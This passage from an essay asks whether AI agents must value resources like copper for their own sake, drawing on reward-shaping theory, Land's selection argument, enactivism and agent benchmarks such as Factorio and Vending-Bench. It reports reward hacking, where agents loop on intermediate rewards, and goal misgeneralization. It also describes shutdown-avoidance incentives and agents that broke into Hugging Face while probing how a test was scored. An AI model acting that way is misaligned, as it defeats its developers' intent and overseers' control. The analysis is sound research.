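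This kind of bonus doesn't really make the agent want ore for its own sake. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with different estimates of value. In effect, the designer has written a guess in the value column of the earlier table and left the reward column unchanged. If the wire plant burns down, an agent that picks up ore and holds it forever gains 0.27 and then loses 0.03 at every later step, so its discounted bonuses add up to 0.

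For the same reason, potential-based bonuses can't do everything a lasting liking does. Singh and colleagues note that the influence of these bonuses disappears as the agent learns. In the experiment with empty boxes, such a bonus would help only if it lasted until the food appeared. The forgetful worm hunter needs to keep exploring all its life, and a bonus that leaves the best plan unchanged doesn't help an agent that can't carry out that plan. These agents benefited from a reward that permanently changed what they were trying to do, and Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover such rewards.

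Robot designers often do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler, direct bonuses.

### When the agent settles for the means

The main drawback of rewarding a means is that the agent may stop there. Marklund and colleagues use a very small example to show how bad this can be. An agent waits in a common state, where it receives no reward. At each step it has a probability ε of moving to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can either stay, with a reward of −1 per step, or move to the goal, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state.

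If M is 20 and ε is 0.01, the agent waits 100 steps on average, and a full round takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19. This is about 0.19 per step, the most that any strategy can earn.

Now suppose the designer sees that the intermediate state leads to the goal and rewards it with 1 instead of −1. Under the new rewards, a full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there. By the designer's real standard, it earns −1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. Any reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate state would have the same effect.

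Marklund and colleagues also prove a more general result about this example. They consider reward functions that mix the true reward with the value of each state, so that a state is rewarded partly for what it leads to. However small the share of value in the mixture, the agent will stay in the intermediate state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They haven't proved this for other environments, but they identify two features that make the mistake dangerous: the goal gives a high reward but the agent can't reach it often, and a state on the way to the goal gives a low reward but is easy to stay in.

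The real examples have these features to different degrees. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent on the ladder could keep collecting its learned reward, but completing the level would have ended the game. In *Private Eye*, another game, an agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, although it was supposed to jump up and catch him. An agent steering a simulated bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its destination, and learned to circle it. A boat in a racing game circled and hit the same targets without completing a lap.

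In the thirst experiment, the agent's aversion to thirst was safer because the agent could return to the food repeatedly and the best penalty for thirst was small. A mine that supplies a ten-year project is closer to the dangerous case, because the agent can collect ore every day but can finish the project only once. If it got even a small reward for each ton of ore, it might have reason to delay finishing the project.

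This can happen without anyone deliberately rewarding the means. Developers often have a system learn its reward function from people's choices, and people usually choose with the future in mind, like Alice with her vegetables. Marklund and colleagues analyze a common method that assumes the choices reflect only immediate reward. If people instead choose between single steps according to where those steps lead, the method, given unlimited data, learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward. A system trained this way on the choices of people who wanted ore to make wire would reward having ore.

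The same mistake could give even an agent whose task is to shut down a reason to avoid being switched off. If it earned reward for each step toward shutdown, it could earn more by staying on and repeating those steps. Russell's coffee robot, by contrast, protects itself only so it can fetch the coffee.

### Milestones on the way to a diamond

A simple way to prevent such loops is to reward each means only once. If the agent in the ore example could collect its bonus of 0.3 only the first time, endlessly picking up and dropping the ore would be worth 0.3, compared with 1.03 for finishing the job. A one-time bonus can still lead an agent to take a detour, so it lacks the guarantee of a potential-based bonus.

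*Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learned to play Minecraft with rewards of this kind. In this video game, players dig up materials and build things with them. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools from it, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron, and make an iron pickaxe. The researchers gave the agent a reward of 1 the first time in each episode that it reached each of twelve milestones on this path, the last of which was the diamond. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without any examples of human play. Other algorithms they trained on the same task got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond.

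DreamerV3's reward function therefore gave positive rewards for wood and iron, so the agent isn't an example of using things skillfully without being rewarded for them. It also doesn't show that every kind of agent needs such rewards. These rewards helped a learner that starts by acting almost at random and would almost never make an iron pickaxe by luck.

Later agents got past that problem in other ways. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented later in 2025, got diamonds after learning from recordings of human players, without practicing in the game itself. It still learned from rewards for smaller tasks along the way. Voyager, which Wang and colleagues built in 2023, after the first version of the DreamerV3 paper appeared, had no reward function for Minecraft. It used the language model GPT-4 to choose each task based on what Voyager was carrying, and to write a program to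 do it. Voyager got as far as diamond tools. It sought iron because GPT-4 had been trained on a lot of text about Minecraft and could suggest iron when that was the sensible next step.

Some agents reward themselves for reaching a means to their goal, but only while the task makes it useful. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called EMPA that learns the rules of a simple video game and then works backward from the conditions for winning. If a door opens only for a player who holds a key, EMPA gives itself a reward for reaching the key, and smaller rewards for getting nearer to it. Tsividis and colleagues tested it on 90 games that 300 people had also played. In 79 of them, its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

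When Tsividis and colleagues removed these temporary rewards, EMPA failed to win even one level of some games because it couldn't search far enough ahead to find a plan. This supports the idea that a limited planner needs something to draw it toward useful things. But the rewards come from EMPA's model of the current game, so in a game where keys opened nothing, they would give it no reason to collect keys.

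Besides winning, EMPA does have one goal it always pursues for its own sake, which is to find out how things interact. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this curiosity with random moves, EMPA did very badly in games that require a lot of exploration. It also starts out knowing a good deal, including that a world consists of objects that can push, destroy or pick up one another. An agent without such knowledge can't work out from a locked door that it needs a key, so a built-in liking for keys might help it more than any amount of planning.

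## The view that competition or bodily need makes concern for resources unavoidable

The simulated agents that liked water or boxes got those likings from researchers who had searched for a useful reward function. The philosopher Nick Land thinks competition will make powerful AI systems want resources without anybody choosing it, because agents that want anything other than more capability and resources won't last. Some philosophers of biology argue instead from bodily need. They hold that nothing can matter to a thing that doesn't have to keep itself alive, and some of them add that such a thing will therefore be bad at dealing with the world.

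### Means that outlast their ends

Land set out his view on a blog in the 2010s, and Pollack quotes the central passage in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). Land claims that Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation, efficiency and resource acquisition, "exhaust the domain of real purposes", whereas most writers treat them as means to some further goal. In his view, every terminal value in nature began as an instrumental one that grew out of proportion.

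He calls this a means-ends reversal, and he sees it in capitalism, where tools that people made for other purposes come to run their society. A company might start mining copper to supply a town with wire. After decades of competition, it may mine mainly to pay for bigger mining machines, because rivals that spent their profits on anything else have gone out of business.

Pollack finds Land's historical claim plausible. If nature is all there is, then love, loyalty and justice are adaptations that helped our ancestors spread their genes. But an end that began as a means doesn't have to stay useful. Sexual desire spread because it led to children, and people who use birth control now satisfy it without having any. So even if Land is right about where terminal values come from, they may no longer help anyone survive or gather resources.

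In *book review xenosystems*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviews a collection of Land's posts and describes what she thinks is his best argument. It adapts an older thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Land's pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land says that refusing it means trusting something else more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. He then asks whether those who choose to think or those who refuse will win.

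A paperclip maximizer could use its present goal to decide whether to take this pill. Suppose the pill would let it make ten times as many paperclips, but has a 30% chance of making it stop wanting them. Taking the pill is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, against 1 for refusing, so it accepts. If the chance of losing the goal is 95%, the pill is worth only 0.5, and it refuses. Land would answer that nobody can know these chances beforehand. That is a real difficulty, but the agent could make a rough estimate, or increase its intelligence in small steps and check what it wants after each one. If it takes the pill because it expects to make more paperclips, it wants intelligence as a means to that goal.

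Taylor doesn't think Land has shown that a paperclip maximizer is impossible, but she finds it hard to see how an AI with a goal fixed by people could emerge from a world of many competing agents. She also warns that if designers get an agent's architecture wrong, some process inside it may take over, which was one of Christiano's worries too. She expects thinkers to have an overall advantage over their competitors, though they may be less ready for a fight because they tend not to attack without strong evidence that the other side isn't thinking. She sees no conflict between wanting to think and wanting other things, such as friends.

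Taylor's own position, which she calls the obliqueness thesis, is milder than Land's. If goals were orthogonal to intelligence, a mind could become smarter without changing what it valued. Land holds the opposite, "diagonal" view that all minds move toward the same goal as they become smarter. Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change values without making them all the same. One of her reasons is that an agent has to express its goals in terms of what it thinks exists, and it revises that picture as it learns. For example, someone who believes that staying the same person means keeping the same atoms may give up that belief on learning that physics doesn't distinguish between atoms of the same kind. Taylor guesses that values are only about 3 degrees away from fully diagonal, though she admits it isn't clear what such an angle would measure.

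If she is right, an AI may not keep the goal it started with. But a smarter AI could move away from wanting copper as easily as toward it, so obliqueness doesn't make concern for resources unavoidable.

### Keeping hold of a paperclip

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, presents Land's argument in a more testable form. It accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. It disputes the expectation that a mind which reflects on itself and keeps improving will stay bound to a narrow goal it picked up in training.

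To win control of the future, a paperclip maximizer would have to learn enough physics, biology and strategy to beat everyone else, while keeping a usable idea of what a paperclip is as its understanding of the world changed. It would have to keep caring about paperclips after discovering that it does so only by accident of training. It would also have to reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive, and hold off rivals that pursued general capability directly.

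The essayist concedes the standard reply that such an agent can do science and gather computing power "for now" and make paperclips later. This is much like Yudkowsky's claim that instrumental goals are almost as tractable as terminal ones. But the essayist says it doesn't settle which agents will survive, because an agent has to succeed at more than one chain of subgoals. Its motives have to last through reflection, new physics and surprises, and the effort of keeping a goal like paperclips intact may be enough to make it lose a close competition.

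The essayist concedes that an agent can use resources well without valuing them for their own sake, and predicts only that such agents will eventually lose to others.

An agent that values copper for its own sake has to work out what its goal means when its understanding of copper changes. An ancient smith knew copper as a reddish metal that melts in a hot furnace, while a modern chemist identifies it by the 29 protons in each nucleus. An agent that had learned to love the smith's metal would have to decide whether copper dissolved in acid or bound up in a green mineral still counts. An agent that wants copper for wire doesn't have this problem, because it only needs to know what will carry a current. So if narrow goals take extra work to keep, competition should remove a love of copper.

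The essayist cites humans as evidence that goals broaden as intelligence increases. An alien who saw a rocket launch or the Large Hadron Collider would not conclude that humans are animals built to hoard calories. In the essayist's account, an urge to explore the next valley grew into an urge to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

These examples suggest that goals change, but they are weaker evidence for the direction of the change. The essayist's own list of what people now care about includes monasteries, abstract mathematics, fictional characters and chess, which some people ruin their lives over. None of these is a good way to get more land or metal, yet people have pursued them for centuries in competition with people who didn't.

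Readers also objected to the idea that an AI would give up its goal on learning where that goal came from. People know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and they go on loving them. An agent that wants paperclips would likewise treat the accidental origin of its goal as just a fact about history, and would need some other reason to change. The burdens of translation and competition might provide one, but then the argument depends on how large those burdens are.

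### How large the cost has to be

The essayist gives no figure, but a simple model shows how much the figure matters. Suppose two agents start with equal resources. One wants only to grow, and its resources increase by 10% a year. The other wants paperclips but puts off making them. It grows in the same way, except that keeping its goal intact uses up a fixed fraction of its growth. If the fraction is 5%, for example, it grows by 9.5% a year. The table gives the paperclip agent's share of their combined resources.

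| Growth lost to keeping the goal | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.8% | 47.7% | 28.7% |
| 5% | 48.9% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 38.6% | 0.9% | almost 0 |

With Yudkowsky's 5% handicap, the paperclip agent is hardly behind after a decade but almost irrelevant after a thousand years. Christiano's more reassuring estimate for the same handicap was for a single race, while Land and the essayist have in mind an endless contest, in which any lasting handicap is eventually fatal.

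But the slowdown might not last. An agent has to work out what counts as a paperclip when its understanding of physics changes, but it can then keep using the answer. Suppose it loses only one year of growth with each such revision. Its share falls to 47.6% after the first revision and stays there until the next. After ten revisions it is 27.8%. The agent's share shrinks toward zero only if the revisions never stop, or if something else slows its growth every year, such as resisting changes to itself. The essayist names causes of both kinds of slowdown, but doesn't say how much each contributes.

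An agent that wants paperclips also has trouble deciding when to make them. If it starts while it still has rivals, it uses up metal that it could have used to grow. If it waits until it has no rivals, it may wait forever. Its goal of making paperclips would then never affect what it did, and no observer could tell it from an agent that wanted growth for its own sake. This is perhaps the best argument for Land's view. The agent still wouldn't value resources for themselves, because unlike the other agent, it would start making paperclips if its last rival died.

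### An early winner and a swarm of ants

One agent might also win before the handicap matters. Researchers use the term "singleton" for an agent that has lasting control and no rival able to challenge it. In the model with a 5% loss, if the paperclip agent starts with twice its rival's resources, the rival needs about 152 years to catch up. If the paperclip agent can disable all its competitors within ten years, the outcome in the table's last column never occurs.

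The essayist calls this the crux and doesn't claim to rule it out. The reply is that a singleton can't stop working, because it has to repair itself, watch for new threats, manage the solar system and police its own descendants, and intelligence helps with all of these tasks. In the discussion that followed, the essayist compared singletons to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated the world they knew and still decayed.

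A singleton would still need to keep thinking, but it could do so as a means to its goal, as it did while it had rivals. The essayist has already granted that an agent can do this. In this argument, narrow goals disappear because agents that hold them lose to competitors, and a singleton has no competitors except parts of itself. The comparison with empires suggests that those parts are a serious danger. But an emperor could never be sure that his governors wanted what he wanted, while an AI that can copy itself exactly might be sure of its copies. The argument from selection depends heavily on how reliably a powerful AI could hold its copies to one goal over centuries, which is unknown.

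Other readers doubted that competition favors intelligence. One pointed to ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings, even though evolution gives them feedback slowly. The reader suggested that small software agents could replicate using almost no resources and copy useful traits from one another far more reliably than organisms can through DNA, so a world of AI might favor huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents over a few very clever ones. The essayist answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

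That answer fits ants better than it fits the agents the reader had in mind, which would change much faster. Thinking also uses energy, so once clever agents have no new energy sources left to discover, whatever copies itself with the least thought may win. A swarm like that would gather resources without limit. But it is doubtful that it would *care* about them, since it might represent the world so crudely that the difference between means and ends hardly applied to it, as with mold on bread.

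Selection therefore gives some reason to expect that the survivors of a long contest among many agents will behave as if resources mattered for their own sake. The essayist lists results that would count against the view, such as capable models keeping their exact training targets even as their understanding of the world changes greatly, or agents with rigid goals regularly beating agents that pursue intelligence. For the near future, the essayist expects most of the danger to come from systems that don't reflect at all, such as a brittle optimizer with access to money, automated laboratories and hacking tools. Competition over centuries wouldn't stop such a system from using resources it didn't care about.

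### Having something to lose

The argument from bodily need does not depend on competition. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about what it takes to understand ordinary speech. Part of that is common sense, such as knowing that "it" means the raincoat when a man says he left his raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet. But Haugeland thought many stories also depend on things like guilt, folly and self-respect, and that only a being that cares about who it is can follow such stories.

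Current language models have no trouble with the raincoat example, and they can usually explain why a character in a story feels ashamed. Haugeland could still say that the models produce the right words without understanding them, but then his claim has less to do with skill. Someone who runs a copper mine has to foresee that miners may strike if the company treats a death underground as a minor delay. An AI that predicts the strike and prevents it has managed the mine well, whether or not the death means anything to it. Haugeland's argument would apply to managing the mine only if a system with no stake in anything were worse at predicting people who have one.

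Enactivists trace this kind of caring back to life itself. Their best-known example is a bacterium swimming toward sugar. The sugar is food because the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself and can use sugar to do so, not because of anything in the sugar's chemistry. Evan Thompson, who develops the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007), calls the bacterium's activity sense-making. Ezequiel Di Paolo added a condition in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). Rebuilding itself only makes the difference between a living thing and a dead one, so for things to be better or worse for an organism while it is alive, it must also be able to register that it is getting closer to death and do something about it.

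Enactivists would say that a mining truck that drives to a charger when its battery falls to 20% doesn't meet Di Paolo's condition, because the truck isn't producing itself. If the battery runs flat, the truck stops, but it works as well as before once somebody charges it, and the engineers chose the 20% threshold for their own reasons. If the enactivists are right, the truck is another example of using a resource well without caring about it, since it still gets to the charger on time.

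### Noticing what matters

Johannes Jaeger and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about skill in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). Any situation has endlessly many features, and an agent has to pick out the few that matter, which they call relevance realization. They argue that no algorithm can do this in full, because an algorithm works on a problem that somebody has already defined by specifying what may vary and what counts as success. Organisms, they argue, live in a "large world", where problems don't come already defined, and have to find out what is relevant because their survival depends on it.

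If this view is right, an AI should run a copper mine well as long as people have told it what to watch, such as ore quality, fuel and prices. It should do badly when something important isn't on the list, such as when the stream below the mine changes color or villagers who have always been friendly stop returning calls. A human manager who could lose her job, her savings or her life would be more likely to stop and ask why.

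Language models are a difficult case for this view because they have learned from a huge record of what people have found relevant. A model that has read about mining disasters may flag a discolored stream even though no one told it to and it doesn't drink water. Defenders of the view can reply that the model got its sense of relevance from living people. That may be so, but a manager who learned all her judgment from books and colleagues could still run a mine well, at least until she faced a problem they hadn't covered. The view would also be impossible to test if its defenders credited an AI's every success to the people who framed the task and blamed its every failure on its lack of a body. A fair test would have to define in advance what counts as a problem that nobody has framed.

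Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio think engineers could give machines the stake in their own survival that they now lack. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), they propose building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors. These robots would have to regulate their own condition to keep working, much as homeostasis keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the range a body needs to survive. Man and Damasio expect machines with something to lose to behave more intelligently and to have something like feelings.

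Man and Damasio tested part of the idea with Hartmut Neven in *Need Is All You Need* (2022). They trained a neural network to classify pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Its learning rate went up or down depending on the picture and the label the network gave it, so mistakes could damage its ability to learn. When they kept changing which labels went with which pictures, this vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

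Something like bodily need produced a real gain in skill here, though a small one in a very simple setting. It is hard to say how much of the gain requires vulnerability, because an engineer could write a rule that speeds up learning whenever accuracy drops, and an ordinary network with that rule would have nothing at stake. As with the worm hunters' taste for variety, the extra concern helps a limited learner cope with a particular weakness. The network's concern, if that is the word for it, was for its own learning rate, and it had no reason to care about shirts.

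### Enough for the body

Bodily need has a natural limit, whereas the survivors of Land's kind of selection never reach a point where they have enough. Suppose a robot scores 0 when its battery is 80% full and loses a point for every percentage point above or below that. At 50% it scores −30, so it has good reason to find a charger. Once it reaches 80%, charging further would lower its score. A second power station would be useful to it only as a backup, like the town's extra suppliers of wire.

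In both arguments, the agent ends up caring about its own upkeep or growth. For an AI in a data center, upkeep means electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and copper matters only as long as the wiring is made of it.

People's bodies need copper too. An adult has to eat about a milligram a day, or around 3,000 tons a year for everyone alive. The world's mines produce more than 20 million tons a year, almost all of it for wire, pipes and machinery, and hardly anyone who works in them knows that they need copper in their diet.

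## What AI agents do with mines, factories and shops in tests

Language models have no bodily need for copper, but researchers can measure how well they run a copper mine in a video game. Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025), in *Factorio Learning Environment*, describe a test based on Factorio, a game about mining and manufacturing. A player starts in a world with ore, coal and water, then builds longer and longer production lines until the factory can make a rocket. Hopkins and colleagues estimate that one rocket takes about ten million units of raw material.

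The models play by writing short programs instead of using a mouse and screen. One simple program finds the nearest iron ore, puts a drill on it, places a chest where the drill drops the ore, and checks that the drill is running. The game sends back the program's printed output and any error messages, and the model writes its next program. The model can read its last 32 steps in full but only a short summary of earlier ones. Hopkins and colleagues tested existing models without training them on the game, so the models had to rely on skills they already had.

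### Using copper and scoring points for it

In lab-play, one of the test's two parts, a model has to build a production line for one product, such as plastic or electronic circuits. The easiest of the 24 products is iron ore, which needs at most two machines, and the hardest is a late-game research item that needs nearly a hundred. The model starts with all the machines it needs and gets 128 turns. The model passes if its line makes 16 items in a minute of game time, or 250 units if the product is a fluid.

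Lab-play comes close to testing whether an agent can use copper well when it gets no reward for having it. When the task is to make circuits, which need copper, a model that fills its chests with copper plates but makes no circuits fails. But the test doesn't show whether a model would go looking for copper, because the ore is nearby.

In open-play, a model gets a huge map, 5,000 turns and the instruction to "build the largest factory possible". Its production score is the total value of everything it produces, with complicated goods worth more than their ingredients. In one small factory, the raw materials alone would have scored 224, and turning them into plastic raised the score to 352. Ore therefore earns points even if the model never uses it, so a model that covered the map with mines would only be following its instructions.

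Hopkins and colleagues suggest that researchers could use Factorio to study instrumental convergence by measuring how agents balance gathering resources, taking territory and defending it. Their own experiments don't study this, and doing so would require a task in which growth isn't already part of the goal.

### What the 2025 test found

Hopkins and colleagues ran each lab-play task four times with each of six models.

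| Model | Average success in lab-play |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.2% |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 7 of the 24 tasks, though not on every attempt. Even the best models struggled to coordinate more than six machines when a product had more than three ingredients. The version Hopkins and colleagues later published at the NeurIPS conference has 33 lab-play tasks and the same main conclusions.

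In open-play, Claude's median score over eight runs was 293,206, while Llama's was 54,998. Hopkins and colleagues also counted milestones, such as the first time a model made a new kind of item. Claude reached 28 and Llama reached 26, so they made a similar variety of items, but Claude's output was worth far more.

Part of the difference came from research, which the other models didn't do consistently. Claude used materials for research that didn't raise its score until around turn 3,000, when it began using electric drills and its score rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. A model that wanted to keep its iron and copper plates for their own sake would have had a reason not to use them this way, so Claude succeeded here by treating metal as a means, whatever else it may have wanted.

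### Missing concern or missing skill

The models did best with the simplest products, and their success fell as the recipes became more complicated. If they had failed because they didn't care about metal, they should have done worst at the start of the chain, for example by neglecting to mine ore. In the harder tasks, they usually made quick progress and then stalled or went backward. One research item needs production lines for iron plates, copper plates, gears and the item itself, plus a steam engine for power. The models could set up the power and the plates, but not the remaining lines.

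Many of their mistakes were spatial, such as putting machines on top of each other, leaving no room for connections, or misplacing the arms that move items between machines. They were also poor at finding faults. When a factory made too little, a model would often check that every machine worked without checking that the machines fitted together, and it sometimes broke parts that had been working. GPT-4o once used the same command incorrectly for 78 turns in a row, getting the same error message each time, and caring about iron would not have helped it find the mistake.

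Even in the successful lab-play runs, 56% of the programs produced an error, and the models recovered from these errors.

Some of the behavior in open-play looks like a lack of concern. GPT-4o Mini gave up twice and kept asking for a reset. Gemini and DeepSeek could build simple automatic factories in lab-play but rarely tried to in open-play, where nobody told them what to make. Gemini once made more than 300 wooden chests by hand over 100 turns. Hopkins and colleagues attribute this behavior to short-sighted goals, which fits what Sorg and colleagues found with their worm hunters. A model that can't plan the whole route from "the largest factory" to a smelter might do better with a small extra reward for smelted iron. The reward would have to be for something useful, because rewarding chests would have made Gemini's problem worse.

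Human players have no bodily need for Factorio's copper either, but Hopkins and colleagues say that they themselves did better than the models with the same programming interface and the same amount of game time. The enactivists could reply that people bring to the game a sense of what matters that comes from having bodies. Even so, people can become very good at using virtual copper without ever having needed it.

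### A rocket in 2026

Newer models have gone much further. *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio*, a post by Madden (October 31, 2026), describes a run in which an OpenAI model launched the rocket after 13.5 hours of game time. The model played by writing Python programs, and Madden's software gave it the same limits as a human player, including a short reach and a map that stays hidden until explored. Madden left out the game's enemies and set the model to a low level of thinking.

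In one way, this run is a better test of the copper question than either part of the Factorio Learning Environment. The goal was to finish the game, so the model earned no points for ore itself but still had to find and mine it.

Madden had planned to stop after a middle stage of research, where he expected the model to have trouble enlarging its factory. The trouble came later, but it slowed the model significantly. The model failed to connect some of its production lines, so it repeatedly carried supplies between parts of the factory. His earlier attempts with GPT-5.5 had suffered because that model didn't use conveyor belts.

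GPT-5.6 Sol carried parts to the rocket, a slow method, because it had failed to build a fast one. This suggests that it lacked spatial or planning skill rather than concern for the result. If nothing in the model had favored getting the parts to the rocket, it could have left them where they were.

This was a single run by one developer, and its result can't be compared directly with Claude's 21.9%. Spatial problems also persisted elsewhere. In the April 2026 progress report *Claude Plays Factorio*, a hobbyist describes spending about an hour trying to get Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to place a standard pair of coal drills that fuel each other.

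Agents in Minecraft also collect metal as a means to another goal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* describes agents whose only goal was to kill a dragon. They agreed that one would get diamonds and another iron.

A different Minecraft run looks more like a loss of motivation. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes how OpenAI's model lost its best equipment and its bed in an explosion, then did little but farm for hours. Vals AI, the company running the test, wrote that the model "appeared defeated". But the model could have farmed in the same way because it had lost track of a long plan, and a player who is starting over does need food.

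### Running a vending business

A shop's stock is also a means, since a shopkeeper buys it to sell it. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine and ordered its products from suppliers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well in its best run. In its shortest run, it couldn't get its products into the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent messages warning of imminent collapse, and announced that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent an email with "EMERGENCY" in the subject line.

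In these messages, the model acted on false beliefs, for example that support staff existed and that it could close the business by announcing it. The messages don't look like indifference, and a shopkeeper who cared more about the stock but believed the same things would have done no better.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version of the test, which lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who work against the model, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so the money it holds earlier is only a means to that goal. A model averse to any fall in its balance would never buy stock, and would finish the year with less.

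*AutoVend* (October 2026) gives the model a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse. Customers can't buy a product until it is in a machine, and each restocking trip costs money. Four of the five language-model agents tested did worse than a fixed set of rules for managing inventory.

A simple example shows what such rules have to get right. Suppose a machine holds 60 cans and sells 6 a day at a profit of $1 each, and each restocking visit costs $15. The average daily result depends on how often someone refills it:

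- every day: 6 − 15 = −$9
- every 10 days: (60 − 15) ÷ 10 = $4.50
- every 20 days: (60 − 15) ÷ 20 = $2.25, because the machine stands empty half the time

A rule that sends someone to refill the machine when it is nearly empty does well here. A manager who liked full machines for their own sake might send someone every day and lose money.

A list of inventory rules doesn't care about cans, so the result is a clear example of using a resource skillfully without caring about it. It is a narrow example, like the mining truck that drives itself to a charger, because people who already knew the business wrote the rules. For their argument, Yudkowsky and Soares need a system that is indifferent to resources and can also learn new ways to use them.

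### What behavior leaves open

Even when they perform well, language models are imperfect examples of a system that uses resources skillfully without caring about them, because they learned from human writing. When a model orders more copper, it may be drawing on habits that people developed partly because they wanted copper, wealth or status. If so, its skill depends on people's concern for resources, though perhaps not on any concern of its own.

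The newest models' training is harder to judge, because AI companies disclose little about the data and tasks they use in the later stages. GPT-5.6 Sol may play Factorio better than earlier models because it plans better in general. It may also have practiced on similar games or business simulations, some of which could have rewarded it for piling up resources. Madden's run can't show which explanation is right.

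An agent in a test may also be pursuing something other than the task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored. A model that mines copper in Factorio might likewise be pursuing circuits, a high score or the approval of whoever gave the instructions. Hopkins and colleagues saw no model cheat in their test, but a model could play honestly with any of these aims.

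None of these tests can establish whether an AI agent wants copper for its own sake, because none included an event that made copper useless, the way the fire at the wire plant made the ore useless.

### Changing one reward at a time

A cleaner experiment would vary only the reward for holding a resource. Researchers could invent a simple game with a made-up metal and train small agents on it from scratch, so that no agent had read anything about metal. Building a machine would earn 1 point and use up one piece of metal. Holding a piece would earn *b* points per step, and *b* would differ between groups of agents. Every group would get the same learning method, maps and amount of practice. The researchers would then test the trained agents on new maps and count only the machines they built.

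Suppose an agent can carry one piece of metal at a time, and a full round of finding metal and building a machine takes 10 steps, during 5 of which the agent is holding the metal. It can keep building, or it can pick up one piece and hold it forever. The average rewards per step are

- building: (1 + 5*b*) ÷ 10
- holding: *b*

Building and holding earn the same amount per step when *b* is 0.2. At 0.1, building earns 0.15 per step and holding earns 0.1, so the best plan is still to build. At 0.3, building earns 0.25 and holding earns 0.3, so a good learner will stop making machines. The informative values of *b* are therefore between 0 and 0.2, where the extra reward doesn't change which plan is best but may change whether or how quickly an agent finds it.

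The researchers should repeat the experiment with agents that look different numbers of steps ahead. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, far-sighted agents with no reward for metal (*b* = 0) should build about as many machines as any others. If Singh and colleagues' results carry over, short-sighted agents should do better with some reward for metal, and this advantage should shrink as the agents look further ahead. If agents with no reward for metal stayed far behind even when they could plan the whole route, that would be a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

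Another group could receive a potential-based bonus for picking up metal, which speeds up learning without giving the agent a lasting reward for having it. If this group did as well as the best group with a positive *b*, the agents needed only guidance toward metal, not a permanent reward for it. A fair comparison would also give the agents without the reward as many extra steps as the search for the best *b* took.

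An experiment like this could also use language models, if the researchers started with identical copies of one model and gave each a different *b* in further training. All the copies would start with the same knowledge of what people have written about mining, so that knowledge couldn't explain a difference between them. It might hide a difference, though, because a model that already understands why metal is useful may collect it without any extra reward.

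Even in this experiment, some agents trained with *b* at 0 might come to like metal after thousands of rounds in which it led to a reward. To count them as skillful users that don't care about metal, the researchers would first have to check whether they still picked it up when there was nothing left to build.

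## How training can make a means into something wanted for itself

Training can give an agent a liking for something that earns no reward. Suppose an agent in a maze with 3 keys and 10 locked chests earns 1 point for each chest it opens and nothing for keys. A chest opens automatically when the agent reaches it with a key, and opening it uses up the key. An agent that wants to open chests will collect all 3 keys and open 3 chests. An agent that wants keys will also collect all 3, and because there are chests everywhere, it will open 3 as it moves around. Both agents score 3, the highest possible score, so training favors neither.

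In a new maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that wants to open chests needs only 3 keys, while the agent that wants keys goes after all 10, although 7 of them will never open anything. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal other than the one its developers intended. It differs from the failures that Marklund and colleagues describe, in which the reward function was wrong. Here the reward function is right, and the key collector scores badly on it as soon as conditions change.

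### The keys-and-chests experiment

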